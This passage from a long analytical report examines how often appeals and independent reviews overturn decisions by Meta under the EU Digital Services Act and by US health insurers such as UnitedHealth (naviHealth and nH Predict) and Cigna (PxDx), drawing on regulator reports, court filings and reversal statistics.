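| Content left up | over 2,100 | 63% | about 1,100 | about 75% |
| Content removed | nearly 600 | 52% | about 1,200 | about 84% |
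| Account suspended | fewer than 150 | 35% | about 5,000 | about 98% |

The Centre overturns suspensions less often than any other type of decision when it reviews the case, but they have the highest overturn rate once defaults are included. This is only because platforms rarely send the Centre the suspended users' content. Meta supplied it in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible suspension disputes about Facebook and Instagram.

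According to Appeals Centre Europe, platforms sometimes say they cannot find the content, even when the user has supplied all the agreed details. Sometimes they send only the text of the user's profile, which is little help. In other cases they argue that Article 21 does not cover bans for repeated violations, an argument the Centre says is incorrect.

The 35% is therefore a weak guide to suspensions in general. It comes from the few cases in which a platform could or chose to send the evidence, and platforms may find it easier to send posts that plainly break the rules. In one reviewed case, the Centre agreed with TikTok's ban of a Dutch user for praising someone who threw a brick into an apartment. Even if all the Centre's reviews were correct, anywhere between about 1% and 98% of all the suspensions it ruled on could have been wrong.

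The Centre does not accept disputes about hacked accounts, impersonation, copyright or child sexual abuse material, which excludes some of the people who most need an outside review. Athenia Rodney, whom Meta banned over child exploitation material after hackers took over her account, could not have taken her case there even if she had lived in Europe. The Centre was accepting fraud disputes by the time the Hansons were banned for alleged fraud, but their case would most likely have ended in a default decision.

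Winning a dispute may not change anything either. Appeals Centre Europe says that platforms do not consistently report whether they carry out its decisions. It knows of some that they did, such as one for a Czech photographer whose artistic nude Facebook restored in March 2026. But it knows of only a handful that platforms carried out among the more than 1,000 decisions it sent them on disputes from three civil society groups. The European Commission nevertheless describes outside bodies' rulings as "restoring content and accounts". Article 24 requires platforms to publish the share of these rulings that they implement, and that share would be a better measure of what users get from the process.

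### From outside reversals to internal failures

Platforms reverse 30% of appealed decisions, while an independent body disagrees with 59%. Internal review may well miss a great many mistakes, but comparing these two figures does not show that it does.

Very few disputes reach an outside body. Maynard counts 14,989 in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints with a disclosed outcome. Many of the Centre's cases come from organisations that look for posts they believe break the rules and submit them in bulk. Campaigners are especially active in complaints about hate speech left online, which made up 1,433 of the 2,907 cases the Centre reviewed. The Centre overturned the platform's decision in 70% of those cases. In the rest, it did so in 708 of 1,474, or 48%, which is 11 points below the headline rate.

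The Act does not require users to complain to the platform first, so some of the decisions that the Centre overturned may be initial decisions that the platform never reviewed. The Centre does not separate these from cases in which an internal reviewer had already rejected a complaint, so its figures cannot show what share of those rejections were wrong.

The Centre applies the platform's own rules, so a platform cannot dismiss a reversal by saying that the Centre wanted stricter or looser ones. However, hate speech policies leave room for judgement, and two careful reviewers may differ over the same post. Nobody has published a blind second judgement of the Centre's decisions, so its error rate is unknown. The Act's funding arrangements may also create a bias towards users. Users choose the dispute body and platforms pay the fees, so a body that often ruled for users might attract more business.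 The certification rules guard against linking members' pay to outcomes, but the body as a whole still has that incentive.

It is fairer to compare disputes of the same type. On removed posts, Facebook reversed about 35% of its decisions internally, and the Centre overturned 55% of the Facebook decisions it reviewed. On posts left up, Facebook reversed 10%, and the Centre again overturned 55%. The periods overlap only partly and the cases still differ, since ordinary users report a lot of posts that break no rule. But the wide gap on posts left up makes those complaints the best place to look for rubber-stamping. Advertising deserves particular attention because Facebook's reversal rate was 0.3%, while the Centre overturned 15 of the 30 decisions it reviewed about paid content and advertising that platforms had left up.

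The Centre's cases show that platforms leave some mistakes uncorrected, unless its reviewers are wrong nearly every time they disagree with a platform. A blind check of a random sample of rejected complaints would show how many mistakes remain. The Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an external audit every year, as KPMG notes, and the auditor could draw the sample.

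### The Commission's case against Meta's appeal system

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta under the Act in April 2024 and announced preliminary findings on 24 October 2025. One was that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to EUbusiness, this was because users apparently could not explain why they disagreed or send any evidence. That supports the complaint to the Oversight Board that people can only press a button. An appeal process that gives users nowhere to write is hard to reconcile with Article 20, which requires a system that enables "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated complaints".

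If users could add nothing to their appeals, Facebook restored 786,034 posts in early 2025 without new evidence from them. A person or system reviewed what Meta already had and reached a different answer. Assuming that Meta applied the same rules both times and that most of the restorations were right, Facebook had wrongly removed at least about 3% of the 23.8 million posts it took down. The second review could therefore correct mistakes in judging a post, but it was much less likely to correct mistakes about facts outside the file, such as who owned a page or who was using an account.

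On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made the changes Meta had offered legally binding, as it announced in *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has four months to carry them out. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), users will get a text box to explain their complaint and will be able to attach up to three files. The wider investigation of Meta continues on other subjects, including deceptive advertising and disinformation.

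The Commission accepted the commitments, ending this part of the case without a fine. It told the German news site netzpolitik.org that closing the case did not mean it had found Meta compliant with all the relevant rules, and it kept the right to open new proceedings. Ströbele Romero (2026) adds in the site's report, *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, that the Commission currently has no open case about Meta's content moderation or complaint system. She doubts that a text box and an attachment will be enough to overturn unjustified bans, and writes that Meta appears to automate both moderation and complaint handling.

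Martha Dimitratou, who runs the monitoring group Repro Uncensored, told Ströbele Romero that the group had documented more than 700 reports of online censorship across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them in EU countries. Account holders told the group that their attempts to get redress under the Act had largely failed. Dimitratou wants Meta to explain who will examine the new evidence and what part automation will play. She also wants the Commission to press for deadlines for lifting wrongful bans.

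Meta's next reports should give some idea of whether anyone considers users' explanations. If reversals rise after the text box is added, particularly for suspended accounts, users probably had facts that the old form didn't let them submit. If reversals stay the same, perhaps few users had anything useful to add, or perhaps nobody is reading what they write. Separate reversal rates for complaints with and without evidence would help to tell which.

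## Medicare Advantage denials of nursing and rehabilitation care

In Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US government's health insurance for older people, when an insurer refuses care in advance and upholds the refusal on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. A Facebook user in the EU who loses an internal complaint, by contrast, has to take the dispute to an outside body herself, and very few people do. Medicare Advantage insurers also reverse most of the refusals that patients appeal, so their appeal reviews clearly do more than repeat the first answer. But few patients appeal, and the high reversal rate raises doubts about the refusals that nobody challenged.

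### From the hospital to the independent reviewer

Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 and over, and more than half of its members now belong to a private Medicare Advantage plan. These plans rely heavily on prior authorization, meaning a doctor or hospital must get the insurer's approval before providing a service. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), a report from the US health research organisation KFF, 99% of Medicare Advantage members need approval for at least some services.

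Patients who leave hospital after a stroke or a bad fall often need more care before they can go home. A skilled nursing facility offers daily nursing or therapy. An inpatient rehabilitation facility offers intensive therapy under a specialist doctor, and a long-term care hospital treats people with several serious conditions, typically for more than 25 days. The insurer must decide whether the stay is medically necessary. *AI-Generated Denials*, a law review article by Ziegler, explains that the statute covers what is "reasonable and necessary" and that neither Congress nor the regulators have adopted a more specific binding definition. Two careful doctors can therefore disagree about whether the same patient's stay is necessary.

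Many insurers pay a contractor called naviHealth to handle these requests. NaviHealth has worked for UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, since July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in May 2020. UnitedHealth renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, but regulators and courts still use the old name.

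A court filing, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), describes how naviHealth divides the work. About 2,000 care coordinators, all nurses, therapists or other licensed staff, handle requests and follow patients through their stays. Coordinators can approve care, but doubtful cases go to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who alone can refuse care. There is about one medical director for every 16 coordinators.

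The contractor also uses a tool called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility based on what happened to similar patients. It also estimates how much therapy the patient will need and how much function she may regain. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, puts the tool's database at about six million people. UnitedHealth says that coordinators use the estimates to plan for discharge and to help decide when to check whether a patient still needs to be there. It also says that medical directors do not rely on the tool when they deny care, that coordinators stopped using it for admission requests in May 2023, and that naviHealth does not use it for rehabilitation facilities or long-term hospitals.

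If the insurer refuses admission, the patient or her doctor can ask it to reconsider. If it upholds the refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent review entity. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) points out that an insurer that loses there has to pay for the care, and that the loss also counts against it in its star ratings, the government's public quality scores for plans.

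### The refusals that nobody tests

In June 2026 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) published two reports on requests from June 2024. They cover 19 insurers with 29.3 million members, about 86% of everyone in Medicare Advantage, according to PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in long-term care. The insurers refused 12% of requests for skilled nursing. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and insurers reversed 95% of those they appealed, as HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) records. For every 10,000 requests, that means:

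- 1,200 refusals
- 216 appeals
- about 205 reversals and 11 refusals upheld
- 984 refusals that nobody appealed

If each reversal corrected a mistake, at least 17% of the 1,200 refusals were wrong. The true share depends on the other 984, which nobody reviewed. Even if only one in five of those was wrong, another 197 people were wrongly refused, almost as many as won on appeal.

The contractor naviHealth processed half of the requests and refused 14% of them. Insurers that processed requests themselves refused 11%, and other contractors refused 9%. So naviHealth issued roughly 700 of the 1,200 refusals. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that were appealed, and UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of the appealed refusals to its own members, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

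With a rate that close to 100%, it is very hard to tell careful review from a habit of granting every appeal unread.

Patients who win an appeal have still had their care delayed. KFF reports that refusals delayed care by five to six days on average, and that many patients pay a daily share of the hospital bill while they wait. Insurers and their contractors turned down 40% of requests for skilled care for nursing home residents, compared with 11% for everyone else. HHS OIG wants the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, to find out why.

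Insurers reversed a far smaller share of their denials for the more expensive kinds of care. The companion report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, gives reversal rates of 43% for rehabilitation facilities and 36% for long-term hospitals. The table applies the rates for each kind of care to 10,000 requests.

| | Skilled nursing | Inpatient rehabilitation | Long-term hospital |
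|---|---|---|---|
| Average traditional Medicare payment per stay, 2023 | $16,000 | $24,000 | $43,000 |
| Refused | 1,200 | 5,400 | 6,500 |
| Appealed | 216 | 1,674 | 2,340 |
| Reversed on appeal | 205 (95%) | 720 (43%) | 842 (36%) |
| Upheld on appeal | 11 | 954 | 1,498 |
| Never appealed | 984 | 3,726 | 4,160 |

Insurers reverse three or four times as many refusals per 10,000 requests for rehabilitation and long-term hospital care as for nursing care, because they refuse so many more of those requests. The reversal rate on appeal is higher for nursing, but that rate alone doesn't show that nursing refusals are the main problem or that the others are mostly sound. Insurers reverse 17% of all nursing refusals, appealed or not, and 13% for each of the other two types of care.

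The independent reviewer should also receive far more cases in the expensive categories, with nearly 1,000 rehabilitation cases and 1,500 long-term hospital cases per 10,000 requests, compared with about 11 nursing cases. Its decisions on the rehabilitation and long-term hospital cases would be the best available check on whether insurers uphold the right refusals.

Individual insurers' reversal rates for rehabilitation ranged from 14% to 86%, but this range alone does not show whose reviewers are better. UnitedHealth refused 66% of rehabilitation requests, Humana 54% and CVS 51%, while the other 16 insurers together refused 41%. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers, reports that for-profit plans refused 13% of skilled nursing requests and non-profit plans 8%.

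### Whether automatic review makes insurers look harder

HHS OIG has suggested that insurers review their denials more closely when they know an outsider will see the ones they uphold. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) allows a rough test of this because it compares three markets, and only Medicare Advantage has automatic outside review. The other two are Medicaid managed care, which consists of private plans for people with low incomes, and the Affordable Care Act (ACA) Marketplace, which sells insurance to individuals. The figures come from the largest insurers' own reports for 2025 and exclude urgent appeals and prescription drugs.

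| Market | Requests refused | Appealed refusals reversed | Upheld refusals go outside automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% | Yes |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% | No |
| ACA Marketplace | 18% | 43% | No |

The suggestion makes sense. A Marketplace insurer that upholds a bad refusal may well hear no more about it, because the patient has to take the next step, whereas a Medicare Advantage insurer can expect someone else to review the case. Figures from one company, Centene, also fit this explanation, as it reversed more than 90% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage and 54% in the Marketplace.

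Other insurers fit this explanation less well. UnitedHealth reversed 81% of appealed refusals in Medicaid managed care, where refusals the insurer upholds don't automatically go to an outside reviewer, so an insurer can have a high reversal rate without that pressure. Kaiser Permanente reversed only 40% in Medicare Advantage, where outside review is automatic, though Kaiser is unusual because it generally runs its own hospitals.

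The markets also cover different patients and treatments, which could account for much of the gap. In traditional Medicare's small prior authorization programme, 63.9% of appeals over medical equipment succeeded in 2022, but only 22.2% of those over certain hospital outpatient services did. The difference within that one programme is twice as large as the one between Medicare Advantage and Medicaid.

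Some of the gap may come from how insurers count reversals. CMS guidance tells them to combine all levels of appeal, internal and external, in the published figure. In Medicare Advantage, every refusal that the insurer upholds goes to an outside reviewer, so every reversal there can raise the insurer's rate. In the other markets, outside reversals can raise the rate only in cases that patients pursue. If insurers' own reviewers reversed 47% of appeals in Medicare Advantage, as in Medicaid, the outside reviewer would have to reverse 38% of the remaining 53% to bring the total up to 67%. A lower outside rate would still explain part of the gap, even if insurers reviewed Medicare Advantage appeals no more carefully. The guidance appears to date from early 2026, so insurers may not all have followed it.

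HHS OIG's figures suggest that automatic review cannot be the main reason for the 95% reversal rate in nursing care. The same outside review applies to rehabilitation and long-term hospital care, where the rates are 43% and 36%. UnitedHealth reversed nearly every appealed refusal of nursing care but, according to Becker's, only somewhat more than half of those for long-term hospital care. Automatic review may raise all three rates, but something else must explain the differences between them.

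### Missing paperwork and cheap concessions

The insurers' trade association, AHIP, complained that the reports ignored the context of the denials, including missing documents and other administrative reasons. A hospital in a hurry to free a bed may send incomplete notes. The insurer refuses the request, the hospital appeals with the full record, and the insurer approves. As with the patient whose physiotherapy notes were missing, the appeal succeeds because the second reviewer has more information, even if the second review is no more careful than the first.

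This very likely explains some reversals. It explains the gap between markets only if Medicare Advantage requests are missing more documents, or if appeals in that market supply more of the missing ones. KFF's figures don't show whether either is true, because insurers do not have to report why they reversed a decision.

Incomplete paperwork also does not easily explain the differences between insurers. In the same month, one insurer refused 0.4% of nursing requests and another refused 23%. Hospitals in some areas may keep worse records, but that is unlikely to account for such a large difference. An insurer decides which documents to require and, when one is missing, whether to telephone the hospital or refuse the request. If naviHealth refuses more requests because of gaps in the file, its own procedures may be part of the cause.

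KFF raises another possibility, that an insurer expecting few appeals may refuse care freely and then reverse the refusals that people appeal, because it would rather pay than risk losing before the independent reviewer. At traditional Medicare's average price, reversing 205 nursing refusals would cost about $3.3 million. The 984 unchallenged refusals would avoid up to $15.7 million of nursing stays, though the insurer would still have to pay for other care for many of those patients. The practice could therefore be profitable, but these sums are not evidence that any insurer adopted it on purpose.

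Concessions could also explain the lower reversal rates for rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, where giving in costs insurers more. A simpler explanation would be that insurers more often make mistakes about nursing care or more often lack the notes they need. An auditor could test these explanations by drawing a random sample of reversed refusals and recording whether each appeal contained new information. If it did, the original refusal may have been reasonable. For the other appeals, doctors could judge the original file without seeing either of the insurer's decisions. If they would have approved the care, the insurer corrected a mistake. Otherwise, it probably made a concession.

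For now, the argument that automatic review makes insurers examine cases more carefully is plausible but weak. Automatic review is still worth having because it gives a second chance to patients who are too ill or tired to ask for one. But it only helps if they or their doctors managed the first appeal, so it does nothing for the 984 who never had one.

Better data may come slowly. HHS OIG asked CMS to collect records of individual requests, including the type of care and the contractor, and to look into the breakdowns behind the 95%. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed, and the companion report's page lists its recommendations as open and unimplemented. CMS is running a voluntary pilot that collects figures by type of care, and it expects to require this reporting from 2027. It has also proposed that insurers publish how many requests are still denied after appeal.

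### KFF's 80.7% and 67%

KFF gives a reversal rate of 80.7% for Medicare Advantage in 2024 and 67% for 2025. The two figures measure different things, so they do not show that insurers became less willing to reverse their decisions.

The 80.7% figure comes from data that all Medicare Advantage insurers send to CMS. It covers urgent and ordinary requests and includes partial reversals, where the insurer agrees to only some of the care. It is a share of actual appeals, so insurers with many appeals have a large effect on it. The 67% figure comes from six large insurers' websites and covers only ordinary requests. KFF weighted it by each plan's membership because insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals.

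Weighting alone can substantially change the published reversal rate. If one insurer has 10 million members, 10,000 appeals and a 40% reversal rate, and another has 5 million members, 90,000 appeals and a 90% rate, together they reverse 85,000 of 100,000 appeals, or 85%. Weighting the two rates by membership gives an average of 57%, which is 28 points lower for the same decisions.

Insurers reversed more than eight in ten appealed denials in every year from 2019 to 2024, while the share of denials that were appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%. Of the 4.1 million full or partial denials in 2024, about 3.6 million were not appealed.

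### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The HHS OIG figures cover requests for admission, while the best-known complaint about naviHealth concerns its decisions to stop paying for patients who are already in a nursing facility. In November 2023 the estates of two patients, Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff, sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota, and others have since joined the suit. Humana faces a similar suit in Kentucky.

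Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, writes that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that the family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. Another plaintiff, Carol Clemens, entered a nursing facility after a life-threatening collapse and learned ten days later that UnitedHealth would stop paying. Ziegler, relying on the complaint, writes that Clemens could not eat solid food or walk unaided, and that UnitedHealth rejected her appeal within a day. Clemens went home, fell three days later and suffered a severe brain bleed.

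If that account is right, the reconsideration failed her badly. Appeals about a patient who is about to lose her bed have to be quick, and a doctor can read a file properly in a day, so the speed alone does not prove that the reconsideration was a rubber stamp.

The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth uses an AI model that it knows "has a 90% error rate". Healthcare Dive explains that, according to the suit, patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time. The figure therefore measures how often appealed denials were reversed, rather than how often the tool's predictions were wrong. An nH Predict estimate could be nearly right for a patient who was wrongly denied care, or wrong for a patient who was rightly denied it.

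The original *Class Action Complaint* (2023) also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. On the plaintiffs' numbers, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and the other 9,980 refusals would go unappealed. But 0.2% looks much too low for this kind of care. KFF found appeal rates of 7.5% to 11.5% for Medicare Advantage refusals in 2019 and 2024, and HHS OIG found a rate of 18% for skilled nursing refusals.

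HHS OIG's 97% figure for naviHealth also does not confirm the 90% figure. It comes from admission requests in June 2024, and UnitedHealth says coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for admissions a year earlier. If that is correct, people and procedures at naviHealth produced those refusals without the tool.

UnitedHealth's main reply is that only physicians deny care, and that they decide case by case without relying on nH Predict. Even if this is true, the tool could still affect who loses coverage. UnitedHealth accepts that the tool helps coordinators decide when to check on a patient. An early estimate can therefore lead to an early check, and at each check the coordinator may refer the case to a medical director. The medical director may never see the estimate but would still be reviewing the case because of it.

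Coordinators may also have had a reason to follow the tool. The health news site STAT reported that managers set a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the days the tool projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. Potter adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a projected 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, which would leave a coordinator almost no room for judgement. UnitedHealth has described the tool as merely a guide.

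The court has not decided who is right. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims continue, which depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. A trial may therefore show how UnitedHealth decided to refuse care, but not how many refusals were medically wrong. The court may also have to consider whether a physician who signs refusals without reviewing them has made a decision.

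On 9 March 2026 the plaintiffs won access to many more internal documents. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce records on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and how naviHealth evaluates, pays and disciplines the staff concerned. UnitedHealth does not have to produce the source code. The order defers the question of whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

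The order also cites *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a staff report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That is a good reason to let the plaintiffs see documents from before and after the change. The increase cannot show the tool's own effect, because UnitedHealth took on the contractor, its staff and its software together.

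In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* of 4 September, UnitedHealth Group (2026) denies the 90% allegation and the plaintiffs' other central claims. It admits that it did not cover Lokken's care after the refusal and that he had appealed through others. It also opposes treating the case as a class action, which the court has not yet ruled on. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for that ruling and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. At a hearing in September, she extended a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and asked both sides to propose further extensions, so the later dates may slip.

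## Cigna's batch denials and New York's outside reviewers

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth may depend on whether a physician who signs refusals without reviewing them has made a decision. In March 2025 a federal judge in California considered much the same question about Cigna, another large US insurer, and let the patients' case go ahead. The patients say that software chose which claims to refuse and that Cigna's doctors signed the refusals in batches. This is an unusually clear example of a pre-filled answer, but it concerns the first decision and doesn't show whether Cigna also rubber-stamped appeals.

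### From two codes to a signed refusal

Doctors bill insurers using codes, one for the procedure and another for the diagnosis that prompted it. Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", compares the two. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, drawing on company documents and former staff, described how it works:

1. Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses for which it will pay for each.
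2. A patient has a test, and her doctor sends Cigna the bill with both codes.
3. If the diagnosis is on the list for that test, the software approves payment.
4. If it isn't, the software marks the claim for refusal and sends it to a medical director, a physician who works for Cigna.
5. The medical director signs a batch of refusals electronically, and the patient gets a letter with the doctor's name on it.

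One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to refuse a batch of 50 claims. In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director refused 121,000 of them. That would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed, but about 2,000 hours, roughly a full working year, at one minute per claim.

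PxDx made it worthwhile for Cigna to refuse cheap claims. Normally a nurse screens a claim and a medical director reviews it, which can cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had simply paid many small bills. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. Its staff estimated that this would add 17,800 refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. The usual review would probably have cost more than that per claim. Cigna added the test. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the team behind PxDx, said it was meant to stop payment for unnecessary or even harmful care, and that everyone gains when health care costs less.

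Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the review happens after treatment, so nobody is denied care, although the patient may be left with the bill. In a July statement, Cigna (2023) said it used the process for "a small number of relatively low-cost procedures". In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admits using PxDx to determine whether certain services are medically necessary, but denies that it is an "algorithm".

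Cigna also disputes the 1.2-second figure in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarises its case, but gives no alternative. It says medical directors approved a refusal only after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim".

The two accounts conflict over whether the doctors reviewed anything, but in both, the doctors decide without opening the patient's medical record. That may matter more than how long they spent on each claim. If a clinic entered the wrong diagnosis code, or a patient had an unusual reason for needing the test, the evidence would be in the patient's record. A doctor with only the codes and the policy could study the claim for an hour and still refuse it. The doctor might notice that the policy was wrong, but otherwise could do little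 except repeat the software's comparison.

*A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reported that Cigna also timed its doctors' decisions on more serious requests. Debby Day, a former medical director, said her bosses warned her in late 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job.

### The case in California

Patients sued Cigna in 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept the promise because its doctors used PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd disagreed, saying Cigna's reading of the plans would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He was deciding only whether the patients had a plausible case, so he did not find that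 Cigna's doctors had merely pushed a button.

The judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified terms in their plans that entitled them to payment. The remaining claims rest on Cigna's duties under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, and on California's law against unfair competition. They concern how Cigna made its decisions, so here, as in the UnitedHealth case, a trial may not show how many refusals were medically wrong.

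Three of the original six plaintiffs lost their claims because, according to Cigna, PxDx had never processed their bills. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that patients can find it hard to prove otherwise. A fourth withdrew under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) dated 12 August. One of the remaining two relies on a 2016 letter refusing to pay for a spinal injection, but Cigna denies sending it.

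Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, asks the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October to seek approval for a class action, with the last written arguments due in March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar suit in Connecticut, *Snyder v. Cigna*, shares witnesses with this one.

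### What an appeal to Cigna added

Cigna says in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* that its medical directors "can and would overturn" a refusal if an appeal showed that the test was necessary. It cites this to oppose the proposed class action, arguing that people who appealed are in a different position from those who did not.

The claim is believable, because an appeal can bring in the medical record that the first review lacked, and a clinic can easily correct a wrong code. *Variation in medical claim denials*, a study of US billing data, reports that 46% of commercial insurers' initial refusals for professional services were later overturned, as were 73% of those for inpatient care. Formal appeals are rare, so most of these reversals probably came from corrected or resubmitted bills.

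Cigna does not appear to have published a reversal rate for PxDx refusals, and the best-documented appeal is that of Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland. He had persistent bone pain in 2021, and his doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D, which a $350 blood test confirmed. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not medically necessary. He appealed, and a different Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records did not show "a previously documented Vitamin D deficiency", although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. He then asked for external review. Seven months after the test, a doctor at an independent company, MCMC, ruled in his favour, and Cigna paid the bill.

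The second doctor, who handled his internal appeal, cited his records and gave a specific reason rather than just rerunning the codes, but the reason was a bad one. It probably came from Cigna's coverage policy, which required a diagnosis that he could get only by having the test. If so, new evidence could not have helped him. One case found by journalists cannot show how often this happens.

Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. If that was right for the 300,000 refusals of early 2022, about 15,000 led to an appeal and the other 285,000 stood. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who did not work on PxDx, told ProPublica that it makes financial sense for an insurer to refuse everything and see which claims come back on appeal.

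### What the federal rule leaves open

The federal rule on appeals requires employer plans like van Terheyden's to provide "a full and fair review" by a new reviewer who does not defer to the refusal.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a finding that care is "not medically necessary" is a medical judgement, so an appeal against a PxDx refusal requires a new clinician trained in the relevant field. The plan must also identify the experts it consulted, even if it ignored their advice. If the plan relied on an internal guideline, the patient can get a free copy even before she appeals. The guideline could show her which diagnosis codes the plan would have accepted.

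The requirements about reviewers and experts apply only to the appeal, not to how a doctor reaches the first refusal. This helps explain why the California plaintiffs rely on the plans' own promises and on state law. Even on appeal, a plan can follow the wording of the rule and still give the patient a weak review.

| The rule requires | The plan may still |
|---|---|
| A different reviewer who is not a subordinate | Use a colleague with the same training and the same targets |
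| No deference to the refusal | Show the refusal to the reviewer before she opens the file |
| Consultation with a new clinician | Let someone else make the final decision |
| Consideration of everything the patient sends | Decide without records that nobody sent |

The appeal provisions do not mention software, so a plan could run the claim through the same program again. The ban on deference would not prevent this, because the program would not rely on the first refusal. It would compare the codes again and get the same answer. The duty to consult a clinician is a better safeguard, but the rule does not specify what she must read. If the plan shows her only the codes, the policy and the program's answer, she is in the same position as the doctor who signed the first refusal. A court might well decide that such a review was not full and fair, but the patient would have to sue to get that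 ruling.

### Nearly half reversed in New York

New York publishes the results of external reviews and names the insurers. Joseph Dov Bruch of the University of Chicago and colleagues analysed these results in a research letter in JAMA Internal Medicine in April 2026. *Huge Rates of Insurance Denials Get Overturned by Independent Review Experts* (Clark, 2026) summarises their findings. Outside reviewers fully or partly reversed the insurer's denial in 46.7% of the 51,394 cases they closed between 31 May 2019 and 10 December 2025. The reversal rate rose from 38% in 2019 to 52.5% in 2025.

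Before a patient or her doctor asks for external review, the insurer has usually refused to pay and rejected an internal appeal. One of three state-certified companies then reviews the case, using physicians and other clinicians who don't work for the insurer. If they reverse the refusal, the insurer has to cover the care. The 46.7% therefore excludes refusals that insurers reversed themselves.

In Medicare Advantage, these cases would go to an outside reviewer automatically, but here the patient has to know that she can ask for one. ProPublica describes a couple seeking coverage for intensive psychiatric care in Texas who found the instructions for requesting an outside review on page seven of a refusal letter. An outside doctor reversed their insurer's decision.

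The study grouped the New York cases by service, by diagnosis and by the insurer's reason for refusing, so the rows below overlap.

| Type of case | Grouped by | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Home health care | Service | 78.4% |
| Substance abuse | Diagnosis | 61.5% |
| Mental health | Diagnosis | 60.6% |
| Nervous system and neuromuscular disorders | Diagnosis | 53.1% |
| Cancer | Diagnosis | 45.1% |
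| Not medically necessary | Reason | 47.1% |
| Experimental or investigational | Reason | 44.0% |
| Drug not on the plan's list | Reason | 42.9% |

Home care accounts for 13% of the cases but about 21% of the reversals, and without it the overall reversal rate would fall to about 42%. The campaign group People's Action (2025) reports a similarly high rate, 72%, for New York's managed long-term care plans, which pay for a lot of home care. An insurer's reversal rate therefore depends partly on what it covers. Healthcare Dive reports rates from about 36% for MetroPlus to 85% for Centers Plan for Healthy Living, but that gap alone does not show that MetroPlus handles internal appeals better.

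Growth in home care cases is unlikely to explain the rise in the reversal rate since 2019. If the rates for home care and other cases had stayed constant, home care's share of cases would have had to grow by about 40 percentage points to raise the overall rate by 14.5 points. The number of cases also rose, from 4,128 in 2019 to 9,805 in 2025, but the study period starts at the end of May 2019, so the annual pace probably rose by only about half. If the additional cases had been weaker, the reversal rate should have fallen.

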